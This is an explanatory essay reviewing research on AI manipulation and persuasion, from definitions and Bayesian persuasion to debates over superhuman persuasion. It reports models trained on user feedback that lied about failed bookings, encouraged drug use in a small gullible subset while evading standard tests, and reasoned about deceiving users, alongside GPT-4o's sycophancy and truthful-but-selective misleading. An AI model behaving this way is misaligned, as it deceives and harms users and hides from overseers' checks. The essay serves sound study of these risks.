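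The conditions are only semi-ideal because Tarsney wants researchers to be able to put real people in them, at least roughly, and see what those people conclude. He doesn't assume they reason well. He also avoids asking what they ought to believe, since an AI built to that standard might hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects to keep people confident in vaccines, and developers or regulators would then be choosing everyone's beliefs.

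Tarsney's definition doesn't fit the ordinary meaning of "manipulate" well. Under it, a chatbot manipulates you if it gives you an old timetable by mistake and you miss your train, but not if it guilt-trips you into visiting your grandmother and on reflection you would have wanted to go. Tarsney knowingly focuses on outcomes instead of methods, and he wants a stricter standard for AI than people apply to each other. The definition is attractive as a safety standard because it covers unintended harm, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with being pushed towards a choice you would have made anyway.

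Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, raises a different objection, arguing that Tarsney's parallel definition of deception groups simple and fairly harmless cases with the strategic kind that could lead to disaster, and gives researchers little idea of what to look for inside a model. Berger would instead bring back something like beliefs and desires, defined by the part they play in guiding behaviour.

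Tarsney himself raises the most practical objection, which is that manipulation is hard to measure directly. Researchers would have to find out what many people would choose, on a wide range of questions, before hearing from the AI, after hearing from it, and in semi-ideal conditions. He estimates that this would take thousands of hours of work for a single model, and calls it "not remotely realistic" at scale. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) takes a more manageable approach that also avoids the question of intent. It measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and separately measures whether those techniques change what people believe and do.

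### How training can produce manipulation nobody asked for

Rewarding a model for pleasing people may teach it to manipulate them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers, who never told the model to manipulate anyone, trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

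The researchers used about 128,000 opening situations, in which simulated users asked for support with a personal problem, help with a booking, advice on whether to try something harmful such as smoking, or answers to political questions. In the first experiments, every simulated user gave what the researchers call "gameable" feedback, meaning that harmful replies could win the user's approval. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. The model encouraged users tempted by drugs or violence and agreed with political views, however extreme. When the booking system returned an error, which users could not see, the model told them that the booking had gone through.

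Most real users would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction. The researchers therefore repeated the personal-problem experiment with a population in which only 2% of users were gameable. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the descriptions of the rest implied that they could make their own decisions. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It still did so when no user was described as gullible.

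Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. The researchers also had another model remove conversations that looked harmful before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Public tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change after training, and they showed none when 2% of users were gameable.

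This is manipulation by Tarsney's definition, at least where the advice worked, since few people would endorse going back to drugs after reading the evidence and thinking it over. The training also gave the model a clear incentive. It is harder to say whether the model intended anything, because a system need not aim at whatever earned it reward. One program that Ward, MacDermott and colleagues discuss was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the far end of a video game level. It learned to run to the far end, and it kept running there when researchers put the coin in front of it. The chatbot may likewise have learned to encourage certain people without aiming at their approval. Researchers could test this by telling it that a user will approve of any answer and seeing whether it goes back to honest advice.

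Williams and colleagues examined the reasoning a model wrote in a hidden scratchpad before replying. In it, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often expressed a willingness to deceive users for their own good. This looks like intent, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion.

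The experiment had no real users, so it shows what training does if some people reward harmful replies, but not how many people do this. Much of what the model learned was flattery, which is easier than changing people's minds. The smoking advice comes closer to persuasion, because those users were undecided and the trained model made them much more likely to smoke. But the setup assumed that they would enjoy the result and rate the chatbot higher for it, which the researchers admit is unrealistic.

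Later work supports some of this. El and Zou (2025) report in *Moloch's Bargain* that misaligned behaviour also emerges when models compete for audiences. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) studied five ordinary models in simulated conversations, with no instruction to persuade. They found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 human replies on Reddit. This is weak evidence of manipulation, because their list of techniques includes encouragement and appeals to logic, and nearly any helpful answer would contain one of these.

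Rewarding a model for its effect on people doesn't always make it more persuasive. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political issues. Some of the texts came from three versions of a small model, which the researchers trained in stages to be persuasive. Teaching it to imitate persuasive arguments increased the change in readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. A further stage, which trained it to prefer arguments that had moved earlier readers more, added only 0.03, too little to distinguish from chance. Both stages drew on the same collection of arguments, so the model may have had little left to learn in the second. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that training a model on people's reactions will make it very good at changing their minds.

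### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Real users met a milder version of the problem in April 2025, five months after Williams and colleagues published their results. On 25 April, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had not intended any of this. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

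The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (reposted by a user on the company's forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). The episode fits what Williams and colleagues had found in simulation, but it was not a controlled experiment, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

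OpenAI's checks also failed to catch the problem. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of those required for release measured flattery. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the test and trial results were positive. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement.

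OpenAI noticed the flattery within days because it was obvious and widespread. A model that had learned to exploit 2% of its users and treat the rest well would have been much harder to catch. OpenAI judged its trials by overall ratings and patterns of use, and the exploited users would have given the model a thumbs-up.

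## How true statements can mislead

A company that feared its model was exploiting a few users might first check whether the model told them the truth. That check would catch the invented bookings in Williams and colleagues' experiment, but it would miss a model that made only true statements and chose them for their effect. Simple arithmetic shows how far such a model could shift someone's views, and what the person would need to know to resist.

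### Five studies out of ten

Suppose you have no idea whether a supplement improves memory, so you give the claim even odds, or 1 to 1. Researchers have run ten independent studies. Each favourable study doubles the odds that the claim is true, and each unfavourable one halves them. Five were favourable and five unfavourable, so if you see all ten, the odds return to 1 to 1, or 50%.

Now suppose a chatbot run by the seller shows you only the five favourable studies, and you take them to be all there are. Each study doubles your odds, which rise from even to 32 to 1, a probability of 32/33, or about 97%. The chatbot has described real studies accurately, so a fact-checker who looked up all five would find nothing to correct.

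If you know that ten studies exist and that the chatbot shows only favourable ones, you can work out that the other five were unfavourable. You halve the odds five times and return to 50%. But you need to know both things. If you know that the chatbot hides bad results but not how many studies exist, the same five studies could mean almost anything:

| Studies that exist | Unfavourable studies left out | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
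|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 6 | 1 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 10 | 5 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 15 | 10 | 1 to 32 | 3% |

Yudkowsky (2007) made the same point in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* with a coin that lands on one side two thirds of the time, though you don't know which side. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they would have reported those three flips however they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If they report every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails.

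The more evidence there is on a subject, the more true facts a selective speaker can choose from. The LessWrong post *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* describes a hypothetical coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Ten thousand flips will produce about a hundred tails, and a speaker who reports only those can convince a trusting listener that the coin nearly always lands tails. A language model that has absorbed most of what people have published on a subject can be similarly selective, because even a false claim usually has some true facts in its favour.

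However, people can use the suspicion that evidence was selected as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. Yudkowsky warned that people who already know the best case for their own side can't assume that an opponent is hiding further evidence for it. They have already counted that evidence, so they should count the new argument too.

### Whether people allow for what is missing

Many people don't allow for how the information they see was selected. *What You See Is All There Is* (2020) reports that a substantial fraction of participants in an experiment considered only the information in front of them and ignored how it had reached them. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong evidence of the same neglect in an investment game. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that players with private information in a simple game disclosed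 good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of the silence, at least without repeated feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot about a pension may wait decades to find out whether the answer was misleading.

An experiment on conspiracy theories suggests that a persuasive AI can mislead people with mostly true statements. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When they told the model to argue for the theory, belief in it rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When they also told the model to use only accurate arguments, belief still rose by 4.55 points, although nearly all the theories were false.

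Part of that fall came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue in favour, it kept 64% of its original effect. About 6% of the claims the researchers checked were still false, but belief also rose by about 5 points in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues think the model was "paltering", or using true statements to create a false impression. A rule against falsehoods was therefore useful but left much of the problem unsolved.

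True statements can mislead through their order and wording as well as through omission. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave language models six facts about a decision, three for and three against, and asked for a short summary. They then asked again, telling the models that an institution wanted the summary to achieve a goal, such as getting more people to sign up. The models seldom dropped facts. Even the model whose omissions changed most differed by only about one fact in every eleven summaries. The models more often moved the favourable facts earlier and softened the others, for example by calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900".

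A model summarising only six facts has little need to leave any out. If there were several hundred, it would have to omit some, and the choice of which to keep would matter more. The test also measured only how the summaries changed, not whether they misled anyone.

Lying still seems to be more common than misleading people with true statements. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports false statements in 51% of conversations with AI persuaders and true but misleading ones in 37%. Human and AI persuaders misled people with true statements alone in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. A fact-checker could therefore have found many false statements. But lying seems to have carried no penalty in that setting, and a persuader that is penalized for lying may switch methods, as Williams and colleagues' booking model did.

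### A judge who is never lied to

In all these cases the listener is missing something. But the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that even a perfectly rational listener who knows exactly how the speaker chose the evidence is still vulnerable in one important respect. "Bayesian" here describes someone who revises probabilities correctly whenever new evidence comes in.

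"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a judge who wants to reach the right verdict and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. She knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He chooses how to investigate, for instance by deciding which forensic tests to order, but the judge knows how the investigation works and he must report its result honestly.

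He chooses a test that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants:

1. 30 are guilty, and the test reports "guilty" for all of them.
2. 70 are innocent. The test reports "guilty" for 30 of them (three sevenths of 70) and "innocent" for the other 40.
3. When the judge hears "innocent", she knows the defendant is innocent and acquits.
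4. When she hears "guilty", the defendant is one of 60 people, of whom 30 are guilty. The probability of guilt is exactly 50%, so she convicts.

The judge convicts 60 people although she knows that only 30 are guilty. The prosecutor can't get more than 60 convictions, because the judge would stop convicting if fewer than half of the people she convicted were guilty.

| | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Correct verdicts |
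|---|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's test | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| A perfect test | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Without any investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, because a 30% chance of guilt is below her threshold, and she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the prosecutor's test, she correctly convicts the 30 guilty defendants and correctly acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is again right about 70. The test changes most of her verdicts without making her more accurate.

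The prosecutor gains because the judge convicts anyone who seems at least 50% likely to be guilty. A defendant who just meets that threshold is as useful to the prosecutor as one who is certainly guilty, so he groups as many innocent people with the guilty as the threshold allows. Under a stricter standard of 90%, the prosecutor could get only about 33 convictions, and about three of those people would be innocent.

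People behave much like this in the laboratory. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye found that participants in the prosecutor's position used a noisy test, as the theory predicts, and that those in the judge's position followed the test's recommendations.

### What a rational listener can lose

The judge does no worse with the test than without it. In general, a rational listener who knows how a speaker selects evidence can always ignore that evidence and decide as before, so hearing it can't make her decisions worse on average by her own standards. In the example, the judge gains nothing either, because the prosecutor designed the test to take all the benefit. The test harms the 30 innocent people she convicts, who would have gone free without it.

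The guarantee disappears if she is wrong about the rule. Suppose she believes that the test never reports "guilty" for an innocent person, but the prosecutor uses one that reports "guilty" for everyone. She will convict all 100 defendants, only 30 of whom are guilty. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that against a rational judge who understands the situation, no way of communicating, honest or not, gains the prosecutor more than the best test whose rule the judge knows. That limit does not apply when the judge misunderstands the situation.

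Their prosecutor also has to choose the test openly and can't hide a bad result. They point to settings where rules impose similar constraints. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals refuse to publish drug trials that researchers did not register before enrolling patients. Chatbot users usually have no such protection and can only guess how the chatbot selects what it mentions.

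*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2026) simulates users in this position. The user reasons perfectly but begins unsure whether, say, vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points towards the truth 60% of the time, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, while a flattering one picks whichever better supports what the user has just said.

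Even when the chatbot could report only true evidence, users who assumed it was impartial became 99% sure of the false answer more often than they would have with an impartial chatbot. This happened even when it flattered them in only one reply in ten. Users who knew it might flatter them, and tried to work out how often, did much better, but once it flattered them in at least a fifth of its replies, they were still misled more often than with an impartial chatbot. For these warier users, a chatbot that selected true evidence was more dangerous than one that made evidence up. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because selection is harder to detect.

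This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which is about averages. The warier users started out treating every level of flattery as equally likely. Averaged over all those levels, and over true and false claims, a perfect reasoner who becomes 99% sure is wrong at most about one time in a hundred. But a real chatbot has one particular level, and at that level its users may be wrong more often. Even a small extra risk affects many people when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

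The model also leaves out dangers. In *Bayesian Persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2022) asked LessWrong readers whether the model could help with persuasive AI. Eric Neyman answered that it assumes truthfulness, and that getting an AI to be truthful is the much bigger challenge. Charlie Steiner added that a real AI might get the judge to do something other than reason correctly. The model therefore shows what a persuader can achieve even when conditions favour the listener, and people who can be flattered or frightened are easier to persuade.

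### Selection as manipulation

The chatbot that shows you five studies and lets you believe there are no others manipulates you on several of the accounts philosophers have proposed, because it leaves you with a faulty belief and succeeds only if you don't know about the other five. It is also deceptive by Tarsney's standard, because it has moved you to 97% confidence in a claim you would put at 50% after reading all ten. It less clearly meets El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, because it relies on relevant facts, but hiding half the studies could reasonably count as misrepresenting the evidence.

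The prosecutor is a harder case. Kamenica and Gentzkow write of his "intent of manipulating her action", but the judge has no false belief and nobody has hidden anything from her. This isn't manipulation on the trickery and hidden-influence views. It probably is on Klenk's, because the prosecutor would have used any test that won more convictions, whether or not it showed the judge a reason to convict. It seems more accurate to say he controls what she can find out. That power deserves attention whether or not it is manipulation, and *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) includes both kinds of selection among its concerns.

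### Rival sources and missing evidence

A defence lawyer would weaken the prosecutor's position. If she could order a perfect test for the 60 people whose first test indicated guilt, 30 of them would go free, and the judge would be right every time. She wouldn't need to care about the truth to do this, as long as her aim differed from the prosecutor's. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) shows that more competition tends to bring out more information, and in Wu and Ye's experiment two competing participants revealed more in total than one did alone. People who propose having AIs debate each other hope for a similar effect.

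Rival AIs help only if their aims differ in the right way. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves that several AIs with the wrong aims can serve a user almost as well as one with the right aims, provided that some weighted mixture of their aims is close to the user's own. For example, if a car buyer cares about both price and safety, one AI that pushes cheap cars and another that pushes safe ones might together serve the buyer well, but neither has any reason to mention that taking the bus would meet the buyer's needs.

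Several sources can also leave out the same facts. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* points out that one biased reporter stands out against the others, but that shared social pressure may lead a whole community to make the same omissions. Chatbots trained on similar text, or by companies with similar interests, might do the same, in which case asking three of them would reveal little more than asking one.

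The other remedy is to tell people what the speaker has left out, or at least how the speaker chooses what to include. The same post recommends that people who can't speak freely say so, since "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes two such warnings. The general one is that an AI may present information selectively, and the specific one adds that the AI has instructions to persuade the reader to agree or disagree with a particular position.

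Readers who see the specific warning know which way to correct, but not how far. To judge how far, they would need to know roughly how much evidence exists, like the listener who knows there are ten studies. For a drug, they can look up the number of trials in a public register. No one keeps a register of all the facts that bear on a treaty or an election, so a fact-checker would have to research the question from scratch to find out what a chatbot had left out.

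## What superhuman persuasion would be and whether it is possible

The first premise of the worry is that an AI could influence people more strongly than any human can. This is a stronger claim than that an AI can mislead people, since a chatbot that hides unfavourable studies can do that without being any better at it than a dishonest salesman. People who argue about the premise often mean different things by it. Some mean a chatbot that wins over more people in a short chat than an average person would. Others mean a machine that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, and showing that this is impossible would not rule out the milder version.

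### How high to set the bar

The lowest bar for superhuman persuasion is to beat ordinary people, usually online workers paid to change a stranger's mind in a text chat. An AI could do this and still be worse than a good advocate, because most people have never persuaded strangers for a living. A higher bar is to beat experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Based on such results, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the best models superhuman at persuasion "on paper".

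Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, sets the bar higher still. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes four rough tiers:

1. The median human.
2. The median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making a sale.
3. The best humans, such as Bill Clinton talking politics in person or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy.
4. Superhuman persuasion, which is meaningfully better than the best humans in several important respects.

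Linch doesn't think the top tier requires "cognitive exploits", meaning inputs that hijack a person's thinking as a hacker's code hijacks a program. He counts as persuasion not just argument but also building a relationship, founding a religion, or convincing each of a country's generals that the others support a coup. He excludes crude threats and crude payments.

By this standard, Linch put the AI systems of September 2026 somewhere between the median human and the median professional. He knew about the contests with debaters and canvassers, but gave more weight to how little AI persuasion seemed to have changed the world outside the laboratory. He and Tadepalli agree about most of the evidence but disagree about what "superhuman" means. Linch's definition is closer to what people fear, but it is hard to apply. An AI might write better than any human but be bad at holding a coalition together,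 and nobody has said how to combine such different skills into one overall rating.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus more on what AI can persuade people to do than on whom it outperforms. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They object that people in many persuasion tests don't have to give anything up, as when someone rates a policy ten points higher after a chat. Even in a test where people gave a £20 bonus to charity, they were doing something people often do anyway.

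That is a fair criticism of the tests, but an AI could fail Narayanan and Kapoor's self-interest test and still be dangerous. An official who approves a dangerous project, or a guard who releases an AI because they believe it will cure cancer, may do enormous harm without acting against their own interests.

### Barnes's three tests

The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes did not define persuasive AI by comparing it with human experts. Her report *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) describes three possible systems and what each would have to do to a typical user, with about a 50% chance of success:

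| System | What would have to happen | Barnes's probability in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Charismatic avatar | The user knows that it is an AI, that it can fake videos and that it may be lying. They talk for as long as they like. For the next few days, they would rather get information from it than from any other source. | 15% |
| Companion | After some months, the user has an emotional bond with it. It affects their opinions as much as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner would, and its controller chooses the opinions. | 30% |
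| Assistant | It is reliable on everyday matters that the user can check. The user therefore trusts it over friends on matters they can't check, and lets it filter their news. | 30% |

Each probability is the chance that a system becomes technically possible, given about $100 million of work beyond general progress in AI, at least a year before AI can plan strategically over long periods. Barnes called the probabilities "very made-up numbers", and they are now mainly of historical interest.

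The tests themselves have held up better. Only the avatar clearly needs superhuman ability, since few people could win the trust of a stranger who had heard such a warning. The companion needs only the influence of a charismatic spouse, but no human can be a spouse to ten million people and give them all the same opinions.

The assistant is a harder case because trusting it might be sensible. If it has been right about train times, tax forms and recipes for a year, a user has some reason to believe what it says about a new law. Passing the test would show that the assistant could mislead people, but not that it was doing so.

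### Skill, patience and scale

An AI can outperform a human persuader without being more skilful. When Hackenburg and colleagues made their AI write at the speed and length of human debaters, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Its lead without those limits seems to have come from writing far more text in the same time.

Whether a model persuades through skill or speed affects what to expect from better models, because a model that already writes faster than people can read gains nothing by writing faster. Much of the speed advantage might disappear in spoken conversation, where nobody can usefully talk at five times the normal speed.

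Persistence can also make up for a lack of skill. Suppose a persuader has a 2% chance of success in each conversation, independent of the others. After 50 conversations, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, since people get annoyed and stop answering. Still, an AI could make 50 attempts on everybody, while a human persuader would rarely have time to make that many on one person.

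Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they aren't sure how much their prediction should allow for limited human patience. If an AI won because it never got tired, they could say that it had succeeded through stamina rather than greater skill. That would be reasonable as a claim about skill, but the distinction would matter little to the person the AI had worn down.

AI systems also differ from human persuaders in scale. The canvassers in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had each held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, according to *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by forecasters at the AI Futures Project. That daily total equals the combined career totals of 20,000 or more such canvassers, though most of ChatGPT's conversations have nothing to do with changing anyone's mind.

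One forum commenter would include cost in the definition, counting an AI as a superhuman persuader if it can win over a substantial fraction of people for less than $100 of computing per person. Oddly, a cheaper chip could then make a mediocre persuader superhuman. But a campaign choosing between canvassers and chatbots would care about the cost per person.

### A crowd against one man

An informal experiment in 2025 tested persuasion outside the laboratory and without a time limit of a few minutes. It took place on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events and the creator of each question decides how to settle it. Yudkowsky had suggested, half in jest, that someone promise to settle a question as NO unless an AI persuaded them to settle it as YES. Manifold's newsletter writer tried this with human persuaders first, to set a baseline for AI. He promised to try very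 hard to settle on NO, allowed any method except violence and other crimes, and privately put his chance of holding out at about 80%.

A couple of hundred people placed bets, and many of them tried to sway the newsletter writer. They threatened him with bad ratings and offered him cat pictures, and one said he would cut off his own toes. The most persistent, a man named Tony, posted long messages every day that were by turns aggressive and conciliatory. He used AI to write some of them and to search the writer's online history for personal details. Tony also came to meet the writer, and turned out to be pleasant and normal. He had a side bet with his son about the outcome, and said it would become part of his family's lore.

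In the last hours, several users pledged a total of about $4,000 to charity. The newsletter writer slept and then settled on YES. He thought about half of the money might have gone to charity anyway, but said that the pledges, Tony's story and his own guilt had together changed his mind.

He concluded that persuasion works like a thermostat, because every push for YES had provoked a push for NO. He also thought that superhuman persuasion would be slow and complicated, so studies of short chats are irrelevant to most of what people fear. He believed no existing AI had this ability, since beating "bored undergrads in a chat window" proves very little.

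Commenters on LessWrong were not convinced. One told him that his price was low, and that an experiment whose result anyone can buy for $4,000 can't show much about persuasion in general. He asked in reply whether an AI that bribed him with its researchers' money would have persuaded him, or whether the money would have. He suggested measuring persuasion per dollar, though he doubted that anyone could define a unit of persuasion.

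The same critic gave peer pressure as a counterexample to the thermostat. When a few people urge someone to drink, others join in, and soon the whole table is chanting. Most advertisements don't provoke resistance or enthusiasm, and people scroll past them. The critic also pointed out that the experiment had not tested an AI, so it could not show what AI could do.

The critic seems right on each point. In a betting market, everyone who bet on NO wants to stop the people who bet on YES. Someone who talks to an AI companion alone has no such protection. The experiment is more useful as an example of how persuasion works outside a study. No single argument moved the man, and most of the attempts failed. He gave in after weeks of attention from people who were free to try anything, and an AI could supply that attention cheaply.

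### Whether one conversation has a ceiling

The best-known argument for a limit on persuasion is evolutionary. Our ancestors gained by manipulating others and by resisting manipulation, so natural selection should have left few easy tricks for a stranger to use. A forum writer added a comparison with mathematical ability, which was under little selection pressure. If humans are close to the limit in persuasion but far from it in mathematics, AI should surpass them in mathematics long before it does in persuasion.

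History gives some reason to doubt that extreme persuasion is possible. In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Central Intelligence Agency's secret MKUltra programme looked for ways to control minds with drugs and hypnosis. Barnes cites it as an attempt at extreme persuasion that had little success. Sceptics say hypnosis works mostly on people who want it to, but Barnes thought it "somewhat real". Her impression was also that MKUltra was not carefully or effectively run. If so, its failure is weak evidence that a well-run programme would fail.

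Barnes also noted that the brain can hold absurd beliefs with complete conviction. After certain brain injuries, people become sure that impostors have replaced their families, and no evidence changes their minds. This doesn't mean that anyone could talk a healthy person into such a state. Producing a chosen belief is also much harder than producing one of the few delusions that brain damage tends to cause. But she wondered whether beliefs about whom to trust might be unusually easy to shift, which might help explain cults.

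The evolutionary argument is better evidence against easy tricks than for a limit on persuasion. As the AI Futures Project points out, there is no reason to expect that evolution brought human persuasive ability to the highest level possible. People also evolved to deal with human strangers, none of whom could recite forty facts about a policy in a minute.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), calls charisma a normal, non-magical skill that some people have much more of than others. He argues that an AI that only matched the best humans would still be formidable, because it could combine the talents of a charmer, a strategist and a guru. He suggests that readers who think they are immune to charm imagine their favourite writer instead.

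Different persuasive talents might not combine in one persuader. Another forum writer observed that words that work when a large, frightening man says them may not work coming from a child. No single character could be both menacing and sweet, but an AI could present itself differently to each person.

Alexander also argues that the best humans are not at the limit. Usain Bolt stood out from other sprinters. If nature allowed nobody to run faster than 15 miles an hour, many athletes would be bunched at that speed and no champion would stand out. Clinton likewise stands out for charisma, which suggests that he is the most charismatic person the population happened to produce, and that greater charisma is possible.

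This shows that a champion's performance is probably not a hard limit, but not how much further anyone could go. It also assumes that more skill keeps producing more effect. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this. They think persuasion has a high "irreducible error", meaning that much of the outcome depends on chance and no amount of skill will change it. Suppose a fundraiser approaches 100 people. With invented numbers:

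| | Gives to any competent fundraiser | Depends on how the fundraiser asks | Never gives | Total who give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in each group | 40 | 10 | 50 | |
| Average fundraiser | 40 | 3 | 0 | 43 |
| Best human | 40 | 8 | 0 | 48 |
| Perfect persuader | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |

If only ten potential donors are undecided and the best human fundraiser wins over eight of them, a perfect persuader can gain only two more. The AI Futures Project accepts that such a limit exists but sees no reason to think humans have reached it. Watching humans does not reveal whether the best fundraiser is winning over eight of the ten or three. The group suggests that someone who had never left their village would not have predicted a persuader like Steve Jobs.

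Hackenburg and colleagues detected no consistent differences in persuasiveness among elite debaters, as we would expect from Alexander's argument if the debaters had reached a ceiling. But AI systems were more persuasive in the same kind of conversation. The debaters may well have been near a limit, but it was a limit on what a person can type in 15 minutes. These results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because nobody in the experiments had to do much against their own interests.

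An AI could also exploit inconsistencies in people's preferences. Suppose someone prefers juice to tea, coffee to juice, and tea to coffee, and will pay 10p each time to swap a drink for one they prefer. A trader can start them with tea, then sell them juice, coffee, and tea again, leaving them with the drink they started with and 30p poorer. Similarly, a persuader that knew where someone's preferences conflict could bring up whichever preference favoured the choice it wanted. Most people would notice the trader's trick after a round or two, and they would reject some things however they were described. But when someone is torn on a question, the order and wording of a conversation could decide their answer.

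### Practising on simulations and on people

Even if a higher level of skill is possible, some forum writers think AI will be slow to reach it, because language models learn about people mainly by reading and get almost no practice at changing anyone's mind. A chess program can train by playing itself millions of times, with the result of each game known immediately, but there is no similar way to tell whether an attempt at persuasion worked.

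Developers could train models to persuade by having them practise on one another. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a small Meta model by having it persuade a second Meta model. The trained model also became better at persuading models from two other developers, Mistral and Qwen, so it had learned more than the quirks of the model it trained against. It was still less persuasive than much larger models.

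Later work made the simulated listeners harder to persuade. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) uses simulated people who resist for different reasons, such as a long-held belief, a threat to their identity or a dislike of pressure. What the persuader learned also worked on simulated listeners run by models that were not used in its training. However, language models may share weaknesses that people don't have, and a persuader could learn to exploit those without getting better at persuading humans.

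Practice on real people is more expensive but possible. Barnes calculated in 2021 that $100 million would pay for five million hours of conversation at $20 an hour, or 30 million ten-minute chats. Academic experiments have been much smaller, though Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and included some models trained specifically to persuade. In the later work with debaters, the researchers withheld most of the transcripts, partly because others could use them for training if they also had a record of what had worked.

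A company with a popular chatbot might not need to pay anyone, because it could search its records for conversations that begin with a firm opinion and end with the user giving it up. But people don't always believe what they say, and some will agree just to end a conversation. Further training on readers' reactions can also add very little, as Dalmiere and colleagues found with their small model. This seems more an obstacle to quick progress than a permanent limit, since a company can ask people again a month later or watch what they do.

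### Months of conversation

The evolutionary argument is about strangers we don't trust, so it is weaker when applied to a long relationship. People have to trust somebody, and friends and partners do change each other's minds. Barnes thought that friends and partners probably had much more influence than any campaign, and that persuasion was limited mainly by how little time humans have to do it.

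An AI that talks to someone every day also doesn't have to change their mind permanently. As Barnes pointed out, it only has to keep them coming back before the effect of the last conversation wears off. SoundLogic wanted to release the AI but later thought better of it. His change of mind would matter much less if the AI could talk to him again the next morning.

It would also learn a great deal about the person. A forum commenter imagined a politician who spends fifteen minutes alone with each voter and keeps bringing up, apparently unprompted, things the voter already believes. Most people would come away feeling finally understood. No politician has time for this, but an AI with a year of someone's messages would need far less than fifteen minutes, because the messages would already show much of what that person believes.

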